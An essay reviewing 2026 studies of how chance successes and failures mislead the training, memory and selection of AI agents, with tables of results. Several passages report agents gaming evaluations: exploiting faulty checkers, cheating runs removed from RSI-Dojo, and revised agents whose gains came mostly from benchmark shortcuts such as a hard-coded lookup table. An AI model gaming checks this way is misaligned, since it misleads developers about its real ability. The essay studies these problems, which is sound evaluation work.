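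The larger effect in this experiment is that one unlucky failure can make an agent abandon a sound method, and an evaluator who looks only for lucky passes would miss it.

### Differences between models and instructions

Six of the eleven models accounted for most of the effect. After a chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time with the lesson and 4.3% with the irrelevant note. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rates were 27.7% and 0%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any of the cells used for the main contrast. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also the only model with a hint of the opposite problem, choosing the worse tool after a lucky success. It did so in 8 of 256 situations with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

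Kimi K3 always ignored a memory item that simply told it to use the worse tool. But after a chance failure, it followed its own lessons and used the worse tool in 12.5% of cases.

Half of the logs included a statement that failures are independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points with that statement and 18.1 points without it. Without the statement, a recent failure could mean the tool is broken, so switching isn't clearly a mistake. The smaller figure is therefore the better estimate of how often the lessons caused a clear error.

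Nakayashiki also tried two revised instructions. One added three sentences asking the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand, and it lowered the rate of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other used the same instruction after successes and failures and let the writer say that nothing needs to change, and it lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither worked for every model, and Mistral Large 4 stayed between 15% and 18% under all three versions. All the failures were temporary, so the experiment can't show whether the revised instructions would also stop an agent from noticing that a tool has really broken.

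The design tests a single lesson, read once, in an invented situation where the model names a tool but never runs it. It does not test accumulated memory, real tasks or training. It also lacks a control in which the memory item only repeats that the failure happened, so some of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice.

### Many lessons on real tasks

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents accumulate lessons while working through hundreds of tasks on websites. They tested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, and repeated each experiment three times. Agent Workflow Memory saves procedures only from successful runs.

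Scores varied more between repeats with a memory than without one in 17 of 24 comparisons. If memory made no difference, 17 or more increases would occur at most 3% of the time, though this somewhat overstates the evidence because each no-memory result appears in two comparisons. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst repeat grew from 4.4 points to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. An early accident can increase the variation because it changes the lessons the agent reads in every later task.

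Task order also mattered. ReasoningBank raised the average score on WebArena by 1.5 points in the benchmark's usual order, which begins with easier tasks, but lowered it by 4.5 points when Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks. Besides luck, another explanation is that some lessons recommended software interfaces the agents couldn't use, because the model writing the lessons lacked the information that the agents had only a browser. Giving that model clearer instructions and more feedback recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling.

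### What training on passing runs teaches

Developers often train a smaller "student" model to imitate the successful runs of a stronger "teacher". *SWE-Master* (2026), for example, discards failed coding runs and all runs on tasks that the teacher always passed or always failed. So the remaining runs are all passes on tasks that the teacher also failed at least once.

This kind of filter removes some bad choices by itself. Take the earlier agent that picks plan A (80% success) or plan B (20%) with equal chance. Only one in five of its passes used plan B, so a student that copies those passes exactly will succeed 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, up from 50%. A chance success can even be excellent training material, such as the one run in ten in which the airline agent opens the fare rules.

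The filter does not make a careless step less common if the step has no effect on the result. If the teacher skips the customer's confirmation in 30% of all runs, it will skip it in about 30% of its passing runs, and the student will learn to do the same. A shortcut that exploits a faulty checker is worse, because it raises the chance of passing and so becomes more common in the training data.

### Filtering by process as well as outcome

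Several experiments have compared passing runs with those that also meet a standard for how the agent worked. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest comparison in *ClawTrack*. They collected about 20,000 runs by strong models and had a language model score every turn for whether it served the goal, was efficient, used the available information and checked its results. They then trained each student model on either 5,000 random passing runs or the 5,000 passing runs with the best process scores.

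| Student | Tasks passed at least once in three attempts, random runs | Same, best-process runs | Average task score, random runs | Same, best-process runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34 | 44 | 0.326 | 0.410 |
| Qwen3-30B | 57 | 73 | 0.479 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 67 | 86 | 0.551 | 0.637 |

(The passes appear to be counts out of 229 tasks, since a rate of 86% would put the largest student above every frontier model in the study.)

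The pass counts are partly circular, because a run passes in this benchmark only if its process score is also high enough, which favors students trained on runs with high process scores. The average task score is fairer because it excludes the process score, and it rose by 0.08 to 0.09 for all three students. The selected runs may still have differed from the random ones in other ways, such as which tasks they covered.

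The gains were smaller for coding agents in a comparison of equal size. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) found that 7.6 to 9.3% of the passing runs in a standard training set had used up all 100 steps without finishing normally. The researchers instead used the original programmers' patch to list the facts an agent would have to discover before writing the fix. They then assembled runs from short stretches of the teacher's work that uncovered those facts, and kept only the runs that passed the tests.

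With the same number of training runs, student models trained with the new method scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than those trained on ordinary passing runs. Each model attempted each task only once, so luck could explain any one of these gains, but the new method scored higher in all eight comparisons, including four on the smaller SWE-bench Lite. With its full training set, the method gained up to 10.8 points, much of it from difficult tasks on which the teacher model had no passing runs to copy.

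The method normally rejects an inserted step if it relies on a file or conclusion that the agent hasn't yet seen evidence for. In a test without this check, the larger student's score fell from 50.4% to 43.2%, so unjustified steps in training data can do harm even when every run passes. But these steps came from a procedure that had access to the answer, and a lucky agent's guesses may do less damage.

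The largest difference is in Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, where agents had to train other language models. The process filter removed runs that involved cheating or bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training settings without looking at what had gone wrong. Students scored 26.1 with the outcome filter alone, 30.7 with the process filter alone and 53.3 with both. The test had only 12 settings, and the researchers don't report how many runs each filter left, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

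*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, warns that keeping only successful runs can remove the failed installations and dead ends from which a student learns to recover. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) therefore sets no limit on the number of turns and keeps runs in which the agent makes a mistake and corrects it. Sahoo and colleagues suggest using their AgentLens scores to filter training data, but such a filter might discard these runs as Lucky Passes.

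None of these experiments measured how often the teacher would pass each task if it tried again. They support removing careless runs, but they don't show that removing chance successes helps.

### The best of 20 equal agents

Developers also learn from outcomes when they try several versions of an agent and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose 20 versions each have a 50% chance of passing any task, and the developer tests each version once on 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true pass rate. The winner will therefore score about 59%, which looks like a 9-point improvement, but it will average 50% in a second test.

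Selection still helps when the versions really differ. If their true success rates also have a standard deviation of 5 points, half of the variance in the scores comes from real differences. The winner will score about 13 points above the average version but will actually be 6 to 7 points better. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much lucky selection inflates the scores of language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Another 600 questions, not used for selection, gave a better estimate of the true score. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

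Using more selection questions produced better instructions for classifying questions but not for school mathematics. GEPA is an existing program for improving instructions. Using a small set of questions in GEPA saved enough computation to try about ten times as many versions, and the final results were about as good. But the reported gains were badly wrong. With 16 questions, GEPA reported an average gain of 6.2 points in mathematics for instructions that were actually 0.9 points worse.

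The remedy is to retest the starting version and the winner on new questions. In Hu and Tang's loops, 64 new questions removed the bias on average and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Those loops used single-answer tasks. Agents' results also vary between runs, which should usually make the problem worse.

### Revising an agent after a few runs

In *Scale and Selection*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that controls a simulated robot arm. Over 30 rounds, a second agent read the records of the first agent's runs and proposed one change at a time to the first agent's instructions, tools or control rules. A change was kept only if the revised agent passed more of the same training cases than before.

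| Training cases | Training score, start to finish | Score on 100 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% to 40% | 47% |
| 10 | 30% to 70% | 54% |
| 20 | 40% to 55% | 51% |
| 100 | 41% to 60% | 67% |
| No revisions | – | 51% |

With five cases, the only accepted change raised the score from one pass to two. In a separate evaluation, the original agent had also passed two of those five cases, so the apparent improvement was no larger than the difference between two tests of the same agent. Later changes then had to beat that lucky score, and none of the next 27 did.

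Only the campaign with 100 cases produced a clear gain on new cases, but that 16-point gain is just over twice its standard error. Wei and colleagues ran one campaign per size. More cases also gave the second agent more failures to study, so better selection may not fully explain the gain.

Testing on new cases reveals luck in the selection, but it may not reveal a quirk that the whole benchmark shares. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled any shortcuts they found in automatically revised agents and gave the original agent as much computation as the revised one. In the 21 settings with statistically significant gains, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. The rest is an upper limit on real improvement, because some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed.

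In one case, the tasks were to find and move objects in a simulated household. The revised software contained a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found, along with fixed procedures for heating, cooling and cleaning them. It passed every task used in the search without calling the language model.
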